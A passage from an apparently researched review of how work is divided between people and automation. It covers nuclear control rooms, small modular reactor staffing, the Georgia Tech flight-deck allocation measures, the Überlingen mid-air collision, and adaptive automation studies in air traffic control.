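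They found that with more automation, people did better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. For emergency cooling, this would suggest letting a computer diagnose the leak but being more careful about letting it choose the response.

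The meta-analysis measured each trend with *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. If performance improves significantly with every increase in automation, tau is 1. With three degrees of automation, tau is −0.82 if performance is best at the lowest and equally poor at the other two. If an experiment finds no significant differences, tau is counted as 0.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to real control rooms. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and most used laboratory tasks that people could learn in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, a replica of the whole control room. The experiment compared four levels of automation for operating procedures. The results for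 routine performance of the main task were as follows.

| Participants | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones, which was not their speciality | −0.82 |
| Active-duty military personnel on a futuristic task | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full-scope simulator | 1 |
| Licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator | 0 |

Only the pilots clearly showed the expected benefit. The nuclear operators also reported no consistent change in workload, and their situation awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the predicted trade-off. This effect was large, with the level of automation accounting for about 30% of the variation in awareness after allowing for other factors in the analysis.

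These results are a good reason not to apply the rule to licensed crews without further evidence, but they do not refute it. A tau of 0 can mean that automation made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one, and experts are hard to recruit in large numbers. The comparison also includes little about failures. Only the study of air traffic controllers has results for how people performed when they had to return to manual work, and it found no significant trend. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether the nuclear operators would have coped worse after losing a highly automated system.

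The exchange began with a position paper by David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop an earlier set of automation levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that individual experiments conflict and that researchers should study more realistic work, but he thought the remedy was finer distinctions between levels, backed by better data. He did not want designers to give up the existing models without a replacement. As evidence that the models were useful, he pointed to the levels of driving automation adopted by SAE, the automotive standards body. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the trade-off model and argued that simplifying parts of it and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

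Jamieson and Skraaning reply that 65 years is long enough to wait for accurate predictions. They note that SAE's levels leave out automatic emergency braking. They add that several airlines tried rigid levels and dropped them because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that do not form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and no one said yes.

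They also want researchers to study two questions that the levels do not cover. The first is whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates them. The second is whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or everyone should be able to follow the exchange.

Kaber is right that designers need guidance before they have a simulator to test in, and the student experiments at least suggest what to look for. But the evidence is too limited for an applicant to predict a crew's performance from a level of automation. It is safer to switch off the automation partway through some simulator scenarios and see how the crew copes.

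### What researchers have added since 1983

The NRC's guidance on allocation still rests largely on work from the early 1980s. Five NRC staff members reviewed research published since then to see whether it could improve the guidance, and *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

They searched three databases with 64 keywords and found 8,729 different sources. Screening by title left 2,088, screening by abstract left 638, and a quick reading of the full texts left 164. Checking reference lists produced another 102 candidates, of which 44 met the criteria. The final set contained 123 sources.

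The search has some weaknesses. To keep the work manageable, the reviewers dropped any keyword that returned more than 1,000 results, probably including some of the most obvious ones. They expected the reference lists to fill the gaps. If all 44 additions from those lists stayed in the final set, they made up more than a third of it, so the keywords had missed a lot. The reviewers also left out research on driving because they considered it too different from running a reactor.

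Dickerson and colleagues examined four areas, the first of which was the mix of methods. They classed 48 sources (39%) as qualitative, meaning that the sources describe possible allocations without measuring anything to choose between them. Another 30 (24%) were quantitative, 33 (27%) mixed the two, and 12 (10%) fitted none of these groups. Quantitative methods seemed to appear about five years later than qualitative ones, but method and year were not significantly related, so four decades of research show no clear shift towards measurement.

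The second area was levels of automation, and 112 of the 123 sources discussed frameworks for them. Most of the qualitative frameworks derived from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels or the later four-stage model. The review found no clear way to apply the qualitative frameworks to a plant in which people, software and natural physical processes share safety functions.

The third area was Fitts's list. Few sources cited it directly, but many followed its logic by giving routine work to machines and decisions to people.

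The fourth area, simulators and data, bears most directly on Price's complaint. Cheap, simplified simulators such as Idaho National Laboratory's Rancor let researchers test different allocations on many people who are not operators. These simulators work best for practised actions and for following procedures. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault still requires people who know the plant, and Pulliam and colleagues found almost no data on it.

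According to Dickerson and colleagues, all 111 sources in the review that discussed keeping people involved favoured changing the allocation during operation over fixing it in advance. Most supported giving the human operator control of the changes. The sources overwhelmingly recommended moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the review counts researchers' recommendations and does not combine the effect sizes they measured. Some of the recommendations also conflict. Nearly all the sources on this subject recommended that a person be the only decision-maker when risks are high, but at level 6 the computer acts unless someone stops it in time.

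### Three operators for twelve reactors

The NRC has practical reasons to update its guidance. According to NRC figures from 2026, the United States has 94 operating reactors, and developers of 34 advanced designs are in talks with the agency before applying for approval. Many of these designs are *small modular reactors*, which companies plan to build largely in factories and install in groups. Their designers expect to automate much of the work and have operators run several reactors from one control room.

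NRC regulations normally require four licensed operators on shift for a single operating reactor. In 2021 the agency approved a plan by NuScale Power, an American developer, for three licensed operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room, or as few as one operator for every four reactors. NuScale supported the plan with simulator trials in which three-person crews handled demanding scenarios.

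The change is much smaller when measured by electricity output. Each of those reactors was designed to produce about 50 megawatts, so three operators would run 600 megawatts, or about 200 each. Four operators at a conventional plant may run a single reactor of about 1,000 megawatts, or about 250 each. The main change is that each operator has to keep track of more reactors.

That matters most when several reactors need attention together. If each of the twelve independently needs an operator 5% of the time, four or more would need one at once only about 0.2% of the time, so three operators would usually be enough. But an earthquake or a grid failure could affect all twelve at once. A simulator test of the staffing plan has to include such events, because the average workload is a poor guide to them.

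Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) list further risks in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. An operator may act on the wrong reactor, or face a sudden rush of work after hours with little to do. Some developers want to control reactors at several sites from one distant centre. Operators there could not hear or feel that a machine was running badly and would depend entirely on their displays and communication links.

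Many new designs reduce these risks by requiring less of the operator. Some rely on *passive* safety features, which use gravity or natural circulation instead of pumps. Others have physical properties that slow the nuclear reaction as the reactor heats up. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that designers should therefore consider people, software, powered safety systems and these natural processes together when allocating functions.

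They illustrate this with a burst tube in a steam generator, the part of many plants where hot reactor water heats a separate supply to make steam. Automation shuts down the reactor, and the operator does so if the automation fails. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, although software could take over some of those steps. Meanwhile, natural circulation carries cooling water past the fuel without anyone controlling it. The operator still needs to see that the water is moving and to practice what to do if it stops.

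The NRC's licensing rule for advanced reactors, completed in 2026, classifies plants partly by whether they need operators. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that an "interaction-dependent" plant may need people to control an accident, while a "self-reliant" plant can control one without them. The classification affects how closely the NRC examines the human side of the design.

A self-reliant plant still depends on people in other ways. Dickerson and colleagues point out that a valve left closed after maintenance could interfere with natural circulation. The plant's designers therefore also have to examine the work of people who may not be in the control room when an accident begins.

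## The airliner flight deck: eight measures for comparing divisions of work

A full simulator trial, like those the NRC expects, needs a nearly finished design, and by then moving a task between the person and the machine is expensive. Between 2006 and 2010, a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked for NASA on a way to compare allocations earlier, using a simulated pilot. Amy Pritchett first led the project, and So-Young Kim, Karen Feigh and others contributed. Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation* describes the group's computer model and the eight measures they calculated from it.

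The group tested the measures on an airliner's descent and approach. Pilots usually find these the hardest phases to fly well, because they have to meet tight limits on height and speed while working closely with the automation.

### One approach, flown four ways

The model represents work as *actions*, such as setting a target speed, and *resources*, such as airspeed. An action reads some resources and changes others. Each action has an agent (the pilot or the automation), a duration and a time when it is next due. The program repeatedly runs whichever action is due soonest and works out when that action will be due again. Meanwhile, a flight model of a Boeing 747-400 updates the aircraft's motion twenty times a second.

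Changing the allocation changes which actions are needed as well as who performs them. A pilot who controls the airspeed directly performs one action. If the autopilot controls it, the pilot has to enter a target speed, an action that exists only because two agents share the job. Johnson calls the flying itself *taskwork* and this added coordination *teamwork*. According to *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014), a later paper on the framework, researchers can see many of the important effects only by running the simulation or watching real operations, especially when the two agents' work is tightly coupled.

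The simulated aircraft descends from 31,000 feet to a runway at Los Angeles, which takes about 28 minutes on the planned route. The pilot always handles the flaps, landing gear, speed brakes and checklists. The group divided the rest of the work in four ways.

| Allocation | Pilot | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Confirms instructions and monitors the flight | Receives the air traffic controller's instructions as data, plans the path and flies it |
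| Mostly automated | Receives instructions by radio and programs the flight computer | Plans the path and flies it |
| Mixed | Receives instructions and sets targets for altitude and speed | Follows the programmed route over the ground and holds the pilot's targets |
| Mostly manual | Receives instructions and sets targets for heading, altitude and speed | Holds the pilot's targets |

Even in the mostly manual allocation, the autopilot moves the controls. The highly automated one did not yet exist on any airliner.

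Besides the normal approach, the group simulated three disturbances: the controller is too late in clearing the aircraft to descend, the controller sends it to an unexpected point on the route, or the aircraft meets a tailwind of 30 to 80 knots. The group also varied the pilot. An "opportunistic" pilot does only what is immediately necessary, a "tactical" one makes routine checks, and a "strategic" one looks ahead. The pilot could handle at most 3, 7 or 50 actions at once, and 50 was in practice no limit. The combinations produced 360 flights, or 90 for each allocation.

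### What the group counted

Johnson collected the problems that four research traditions had found with function allocation, and grouped them into eight. Each has its own measure.

| Measure | How the group assessed it |
|---|---|
| Workload | The pilot's actions, their total duration, and how far and for how long they exceeded the pilot's limit |
| Coherency of the allocation | The percentage of functions that belong wholly to one agent |
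| Mismatches between responsibility and authority | Functions that the automation performs but the pilot answers for, and the monitoring actions they cause |
| Interruptions by automation | Times when the automation interrupts a briefing or checklist |
| Automation used outside its limits | Time spent well off the target speed or altitude, or needing a faster descent than the limit allows |
| Human adaptation to context | The modeller's judgement of whether the allocation suits the different ways in which pilots work |
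| Stability of the person's work | The percentage of the pilot's actions that the pilot did not expect, or expected but could not time |
| Mission performance | Thrust used, time to land, and air traffic restrictions broken |

The first measure reflects task load rather than strain, because the group had no data on how much strain each action causes. A glance at the altimeter counts as one action, and so does a change to the programmed route. Adding up durations helps, but a tense five seconds still counts the same as a relaxed five seconds. "Authority" also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, namely that an agent has the job of performing a function. None of the eight measures quantifies the person's share in determining the outcome, which Douer and Meyer calculate using entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

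### The coherency percentage

To calculate coherency, the modeller first draws the work as a hierarchy. The approach model has 21 functions on four levels. The top level has two goals, flying safely and flying efficiently. The second has three broad functions, the third has six narrower ones such as managing communication, and the fourth has ten detailed ones such as controlling heading.

In the highly automated allocation, each of the ten detailed functions belongs wholly to either the pilot or the automation, as do four of the six functions on the next level up. The two agents share the other two, which are managing the aircraft's energy (its height and speed) and managing communication. No function above that level belongs wholly to one agent, so the score is 14 out of 21, or 67%. In the mostly automated allocation, the pilot takes over all the communication, which raises the score to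 15 out of 21, or 71%.

The mixed allocation also scores 67%, and the mostly manual one scores 76%. Johnson acknowledges that the percentages reflect the modeller's choices as much as they reflect the allocation, but argues that comparing allocations is still useful if the hierarchy correctly shows how each function serves the ones above it.

Even comparisons between allocations can depend on how the hierarchy is drawn. If another modeller thought "managing communication" added nothing and linked its parts directly to the level above, the hierarchy would have 20 functions. The highly automated allocation would lose a function that it had split and score 14 out of 20, or 70%. The mixed allocation would lose one that belonged wholly to the pilot and score 13 out of 20, or 65%. The two allocations had tied, but would now be five percentage points apart with no change in the work on the flight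 deck.

A bad division of work can also score high. An aircraft on which one agent did everything would score 100%, even if that agent was an exhausted pilot or an unsupervised computer. The percentage is most useful for finding functions that the designer has split, such as communication in the highly automated allocation, where the automation receives the controller's instructions but the pilot must confirm them and change radio frequencies.

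Johnson also suggests counting *resource conflicts* during a simulation. These occur when two agents try to set the same variable, for example when each chooses a different rate of descent. This count depends less on how the modeller groups the functions.

### Why automating a task may save little work

Suppose managing altitude takes a pilot 60 seconds of work during a descent, including 15 seconds reading the altimeter. The pilot also needs the altitude to know when to extend the flaps and start the landing checklist. If the automation takes over managing altitude, the pilot still has to spend those 15 seconds reading the altimeter, so the pilot saves 45 seconds.

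A pilot who is still responsible for the altitude must also check that the automation is managing it properly. If automation cut a 60-second task to 15 seconds, six checks of five seconds each would raise the total to 45 seconds, so the pilot would save only 15 seconds. Ten checks would raise it to 65 seconds, slightly longer than the task took without automation.

These numbers are invented, but the model has the same structure. Pilots who manage the waypoints themselves know which one comes next. When the flight computer manages them, the pilot has three separate actions: monitoring progress along the route, confirming the next waypoint and checking the distance to it.

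Responsibility determines much of this extra work. Johnson counts three mismatched functions in the highly automated allocation, because the automation handles the waypoints, the vertical path and communication while the pilot is responsible for all of them. There are two mismatches in the mostly automated allocation, one in the mixed allocation and none in the mostly manual allocation.

The score of zero depends on the assumption that the automation can be responsible for holding a heading, speed and rate of descent because regulators have certified it to do so. If responsibility means having to answer to others, an autopilot cannot be responsible for anything. Counting those three functions as mismatches would raise the scores to six, five, four and three. The order would stay the same, but even the mostly manual allocation would require the pilot to supervise the automation.

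### How the four allocations compared

Johnson gives exact figures for several of the measures. The action counts are averages for flights with practically no limit on the pilot's capacity.

| Result | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions per flight | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Coherency | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Mismatched functions | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
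| Interruptions per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds more than 400 feet off the planned path after a late descent | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

The mixed allocation required the most work, because the pilot had to set targets for the vertical path and also monitor the automation that was following the route. The actions in this allocation took 2,396 seconds in total, but the planned route takes about 1,660 seconds, so the pilot would have needed to do about 1.4 things at once on average.

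Johnson concludes that automation changed the kind of work without reducing the total, because the highly automated and mostly manual allocations did not differ significantly. But the highly automated one required 30% fewer actions, a difference the test probably failed to detect because it pooled opportunistic, tactical and strategic pilots, who monitor very different amounts, and treated the variation between them as noise. The evidence that the kind of work changed is stronger, because most of the pilot's actions in the two more automated allocations were monitoring.

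That made these allocations vulnerable when the pilot was busy. When the simulated pilot could do only three actions at once, it delayed or interrupted monitoring first, because the group had usually given monitoring a lower priority than other work. An opportunistic pilot did none of the monitoring that the mismatches required, even with no limit on simultaneous actions.

The more automated allocations had fewer interruptions. Most of the difference came from a message for the pilot to add drag, which appeared when the aircraft was flying too fast. The automation controlled speed more closely, so this message appeared less often.

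The more manual allocations did better on stability, with a smaller percentage of unexpected actions. But the pilot also performed more actions in those allocations, which lowers the percentage. Fifty unexpected actions would be 9% of 543 actions but 6% of 773.

Thrust and time to land hardly differed between the allocations. The number of air traffic restrictions broken did differ, but which allocations did better depended on the disturbance. After a late clearance, the more manual allocations broke fewer restrictions because the pilot could calculate a steep descent and set it directly. In the more automated allocations, the flight computer had a preset limit on its rate of descent. With a tailwind, the more automated allocations did better because the computer adjusted the path continuously, while the pilot adjusted it only at intervals.

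Strategic pilots could partly make up for the computer's limit. When the clearance was late, they slowed the aircraft in advance and broke fewer restrictions in the two more automated allocations. But with a tailwind, strategic pilots did worst in the mostly manual allocation. This may be a flaw in the simulation. The wind brought the aircraft to its assigned altitude early, and it had to level off and wait because the simulated controller gave the next instruction at a fixed time. A real controller might have cleared it to descend sooner.

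To assess human adaptation, the group considered which equipment suited which kind of pilot. The keyboard for programming the flight computer suited pilots who plan ahead, while the panel for setting immediate targets suited those following a routine. Neither suited an opportunistic pilot, who needs the most urgent information to be obvious but has to search several displays for it.

No allocation was best on every measure, and Johnson gives no weights for combining them. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), a later paper on the same eight measures, also recommends examining them together to find trade-offs. The designer still has to decide how many extra actions to accept to avoid one mismatch. Ruling out a poor option is easier. For example, the mixed allocation in the table beats the mostly manual one only on interruptions, and by a trivial margin.

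Johnson considers the measures validated to the extent that they picked up known problems with automation, but the group had built some of those problems into the model. For example, they assumed that the pilot would not notice the flight computer's limit on the rate of descent. The simulation usefully showed the consequences of that assumption, but not how often real pilots miss the limit. The simulated pilot also never forgot an interrupted task or changed its way of working during a flight. Johnson recommends comparing the results with those of real pilots.

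Johnson also suggests that an aircraft could calculate many of the measures during a flight and identify when another allocation would score better. The tailwind and late-descent results suggest why this might help, but the group tested only fixed allocations. An adaptive system would also need the missing weights for the measures to choose between allocations that each scored better on different ones.

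### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also had TCAS, a collision avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS are in danger of colliding, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

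Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings. The timeline below follows its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev crew starts to descend; TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing |
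| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

A copilot in the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was issuing a "climb" command. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot questioned the descent, but he was sitting behind the two pilots at the controls and had no official role on the flight.

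The controller was working alone at two workstations with separate radio frequencies while his colleague rested. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen, and he could not phone the airport there because of a telephone fault. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an alert on their own system and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but the main telephone system was off for most of that time and nobody answered.

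According to the BFU, the controller had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev crew to descend and still keep the required separation, but he told them a minute later.

### What the measures would have shown beforehand

To apply the eight measures before the accident, an analyst would have had to extend the Georgia Tech model. Its controller is only a script that issues instructions at set times, and its functions do not include TCAS. Simulating the flight deck in more detail would not have helped if the model still left out TCAS, the other source of instructions.

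With both included, the analyst would probably have found the problem by checking for mismatches between responsibility and authority, which requires writing down who performs each function and who answers for it. The rules gave no consistent answer for avoiding an imminent collision. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their best judgement, while a mainly technical one warned them not to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited such manoeuvres, but it also described correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions. An analyst could have found this contradiction by reading the documents, without running a simulation.

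The analyst would also have found a gap in the controller's responsibility. Under ICAO procedures, once a crew left their assigned path to follow TCAS, the controller was no longer responsible for separating their aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. But the controller could learn of the manoeuvre only by radio. The Boeing crew did not report theirs until 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, partly because the radio frequency was busy. By then the controller had turned back to the Airbus, thinking he had solved the problem.

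A simulation could also have shown a resource conflict, because the controller and TCAS were both directing the Tupolev's rate of climb or descent. The conflict would not have occurred in every run with a late instruction. If TCAS had told the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb, its instructions would have matched the controller's. The analyst would therefore have needed to vary the aircraft's positions and the controller's timing to find it.

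An analyst could have used the measure of automation used outside its limits to find a weakness in TCAS by simulating a crew that disobeyed it. TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only under certain conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. At Überlingen, both aircraft were descending, and those conditions were never met.

Workload would have been a less informative measure. The controller had only three aircraft, and the BFU thinks one person could generally have handled them safely. He might even have appeared to have too little to do in a count of tasks over the whole night. The analyst would have found the overload only by simulating a late arrival, a telephone fault and maintenance on the radar system together. The measure of interruptions counts only those by automation, so it would also have left out the two radio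 calls from the Airbus crew that drew the controller away.

Mission performance might have been falsely reassuring. For years, managers had tolerated having a single controller on duty at quiet times of night, and a record without collisions would have made this seem safe. The one warning was in May 2001, when two aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed while the same controller was working alone.

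The measures could not have predicted which instruction the Tupolev crew would follow, because a modeller would have had to decide in advance how the simulated crew would respond. There was little evidence for that decision, since the crew had completed a TCAS course but without simulator practice. The BFU thinks they would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, and he began speaking only seven seconds before TCAS issued its instruction. The measures also do not give the probability that so many failures would occur on the same night.

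In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following TCAS would be too dangerous. It later recommended developing an automatic link to send TCAS instructions to controllers, so they would no longer depend on a radio call to learn that a crew was following one.

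## Air traffic control: automation that takes over tasks when traffic rises

On the night of the Überlingen collision, the Zurich controller's workload rose within a few minutes from light to more than he could handle, and no equipment took over any of his tasks. Adaptive automation is meant to take over some of a controller's tasks at such moments and return them when the workload falls. Rouse published the idea in 1976, but most work since then has been experimental, and few systems have reached control rooms.

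### A loop with two thresholds

An adaptive system repeatedly measures something, such as the number of aircraft in a controller's sector, and compares it with a threshold. When the measurement is above the threshold, the machine takes over some of the controller's tasks. It returns them when the measurement falls back below.

*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) lists several bases for deciding when automation should take over a task: critical events (such as a malfunction), a drop in the operator's performance, physiological signals, and models of how the operator should be behaving. Counting aircraft is simpler than most of these, but it measures task load, not the strain on the controller.

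Suppose a program takes over handoffs, the routine work of passing aircraft to the next sector, whenever there are 15 or more aircraft, and returns the task to the controller when there are fewer. Traffic rarely rises smoothly past such a threshold, so the table shows who has the task during ten minutes in which the count hovers around 15. In the last row, the program instead takes over at 16 aircraft and gives the task back at 13.

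| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| One threshold | Person | Program | Person | Program | Person | Program | Program | Person | Program | Person |
| Two thresholds | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Program | Program | Program | Program | Person |

With one threshold, the task switches between the controller and the automation eight times, and the controller has to keep checking who is responsible for it. Using two thresholds reduces the number of switches to two. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds *hysteresis*, and thermostats have one to avoid turning on and off repeatedly. The disadvantage is that the controller gets no help in minutes 2 and 4, when there are 15 aircraft. Designers can also require the aircraft count to stay past a threshold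 for a set time before any task moves.

The gap between the thresholds for taking over a task and giving it back may have to be wider if the system measures workload, because the program's help changes the measurement. Suppose the program takes over at a workload of 65 out of 100 and its help lowers workload by 15 points. A controller at 66 drops to 51. If the program gives the task back at 55, it does so immediately, workload returns to 66, and the cycle repeats. Setting the lower threshold below 50 prevents this. A count of aircraft doesn't have this problem, because taking over handoffs doesn't remove aircraft from the sector.

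### Which kind of help works when it comes and goes

In an early test in the Netherlands, Brian Hilburn and colleagues had experienced controllers manage simulated airport arrivals. A program calculated descent paths, looked for conflicts and suggested solutions. The controllers worked without it, with it all the time, or with it only in heavy traffic. Kaber and colleagues report that the last, adaptive version produced the smallest increase in mental workload. This is encouraging, because the always-on version gave at least as much help. But the increase might also have been small because controllers with the adaptive version worked harder in quiet periods, when they had no help.

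Kaber and colleagues then asked which of the four stages of a task benefits most from this kind of help. They tested 40 students in five groups of eight. The students had to find aircraft on a radar screen and clear them to land before the aircraft collided or reached the centre. They could see only the part of the screen inside a small movable window. Four of the groups each got automatic help with one stage.

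| Stage | Help |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Moves the window around the screen to find aircraft |
| Analysing information | Shows a table of aircraft with their speeds, distances and possible collisions |
| Choosing an action | Lists the aircraft in order of priority |
| Carrying out the action | Completes a clearance after one click instead of two |

The students also watched a gauge on a second screen and corrected its pointer when it left the green zone. Their score on the gauge determined when they got help. The experimenters calculated each student's average score in training and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the score varied. Help came on when the score fell one standard deviation below the average and went off when it rose one standard deviation above. A student who averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would get help below 70% and lose it at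 90%. An experimenter pressed a key to make each switch, and the students got no warning.

The group that had automated help with carrying out actions cleared the largest share of aircraft while the help was on, though the difference was only marginally significant. In the second of two trials, this group also did better during its manual periods than the group that never had help.

Students did worse on the gauge when they had the table of aircraft information than when they didn't, probably because they spent time studying it. This also interfered with the trigger, which depended on the assumption that help would reduce the load. A student had to score above average on the gauge for the table to go away, and having the table made that harder.

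The groups saw different numbers of aircraft, which weakens the comparison between stages. To keep the difficulty roughly equal, the experimenters showed five aircraft at a time to the groups with help in acquiring information or carrying out actions, and six to the groups with help in analysis or choice. The groups that did better on the gauge while they had help therefore also had fewer aircraft.

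A later experiment with a more realistic simulation had partly different results. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005) had eight people try all four kinds of help and a manual version, stopping the simulation at random moments to blank the screen and ask about the aircraft. Participants knew the basic facts best when they had help with acquiring information. Help with carrying out actions did less well this time. In the manual periods, participants landed fewer aircraft when they had been getting this help than when they had been getting help with acquiring or analysing information.

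The two experiments automated different actions, which may explain the disagreement. In the 2002 experiment, the help saved the student a click. In the 2005 experiment, it transferred aircraft near the airport from the participant to an automatic control tower. The 2005 experiment also tested help with choosing an action. Surprisingly, participants had more conflicts when the program recommended solutions than when it only displayed a table. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants may have waited for the program to warn them. The evidence for adaptive help is therefore most consistent for help with acquiring information, and it comes from small laboratory studies.

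### Conflict resolution at three times the traffic

Adaptive automation only makes sense if the best division of work depends on the amount of traffic. Homola (2008), in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, tested this at a NASA laboratory with four retired controllers, four pilots who had recently graduated in aviation and one student who hoped to become a controller. They worked with about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft at a time in two combined sectors, with 30 representing current traffic.

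In the manual mode, participants used a planning tool to work out new flight paths for aircraft in conflict. In the interactive mode, they could also ask an algorithm for a solution and accept, change or reject it. In the automated mode, the algorithm resolved every conflict by itself, trying turns first, then climbs, then descents. Software found the conflicts in all three modes, and participants had no other duties, so the experiment compared only how well people and the algorithm resolved them.

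The number of conflicts, like the number of possible pairs of aircraft, grew much faster than traffic. Half an hour of current traffic contained about 8 conflicts. Twice the traffic produced about 32, and the two scenarios with three times the traffic produced 61 and 73, or more than two a minute.

Homola found that automation improved safety and efficiency, especially in heavy traffic, and that it reduced workload. Participants generally found the algorithm's solutions acceptable. On four occasions a participant gave up during a run, each time in the manual mode with three times the traffic.

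Homola also reported on this comparison in a paper with Thomas Prevot and Joey Mercer. Claudatos (2018) writes in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* that they found people could manage the heaviest traffic only with the algorithm's help. But when the retired controllers had enough time, their solutions caused less delay than the algorithm's. This supports the premise of adaptive automation, since the better performer changed with the load. It doesn't show that switching modes during a run works, because each run used one mode throughout.

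### Does automation disrupt work in light traffic?

If automation did harm in light traffic, that would be another reason to switch it off at those times. Claudatos examined data from eight retired controllers who marked pairs of aircraft they expected to come too close. The controllers either did routine tasks themselves, such as handoffs and radio check-ins, or left them to automation. Traffic was at the current level or 20% above it.

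| Traffic | Routine tasks | Average warning before aircraft came too close | Conflicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Manual | 247 seconds | 5% |
| Current | Automated | 259 seconds | 3% |
| 20% higher | Manual | 304 seconds | 11% |
| 20% higher | Automated | 286 seconds | 4% |

The average results in this thesis do not support its abstract's suggestion that automation may disrupt work in light traffic. According to the abstract, controllers were slowest to detect conflicts when they had automation and fewer aircraft. But at the current traffic level, they gave slightly more warning with automation and missed fewer conflicts. They gave the least warning when they did the routine tasks themselves.

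Warning time is also a doubtful measure of performance, because controllers gave more warning in heavier traffic while missing more conflicts. Claudatos suggests that when controllers had time, they may have watched a pair of aircraft for longer to be sure. The share of missed conflicts is easier to interpret. The extra traffic raised it from 5% to 11% when controllers did the routine tasks, but only from 3% to 4% when automation did them. This result is promising but not firm, because the study had only eight controllers and about ten conflicts in each run.

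Two earlier studies that Claudatos reviews give better evidence of disruption, but not in light traffic. In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman found that controllers who only monitored heavy traffic noticed conflicts much later than those who actively controlled it. In 1999, Ben Willems and Todd Truitt found that monitoring controllers remembered less about the traffic but did not rate their own awareness lower. An adaptive system that left the controller only monitoring at busy times could therefore do harm when it was meant to help most, and the controller might not notice. Automating handoffs and check-ins is less risky because the controller still has to separate the aircraft.

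### The Delft system: a trigger based on decisions

A system that waits for high workload offers help only after the controller is in difficulty. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands tried to offer help earlier by looking for decisions that would create more work later. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, call these decisions *self-complicating*. They cite a study in which half of the solutions that controllers chose after a short-term conflict alert led to further conflicts that also triggered alerts.

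The Delft program projects the path of every aircraft in a straight line and works out how close each pair will come. A pair is critical if the two aircraft will come within five nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. When the controller turns an aircraft, the program counts the critical pairs before and after the turn.

Suppose aircraft A and B are in conflict, and the controller turns A to the left. A is now clear of B but heading towards both C and D, so one critical pair has become two. This may have been unavoidable, so the program also tests four standard solutions: turning either A or B to the left or right. It counts the decision as self-complicating only if the best of these would have added fewer critical pairs.

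After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the threshold, the program starts to propose its own solutions. It scores the four standard turns with a cost formula and proposes the cheapest:

*C* = *w*₁*t* + *w*₂|Δ*ψ*| + *w*₃*d* + *w*₄*v* + *w*₅Δ*N*

Here *t* is the time until the two aircraft are closest, Δ*ψ* is the size of the turn, *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, *v* is the airspeed, and Δ*N* is the change in the number of critical pairs. The researchers adjusted the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₅, for different types of conflict until the results resembled real controllers' best practices. For example, controllers usually turn the slower of two crossing aircraft so that it passes behind the faster one.

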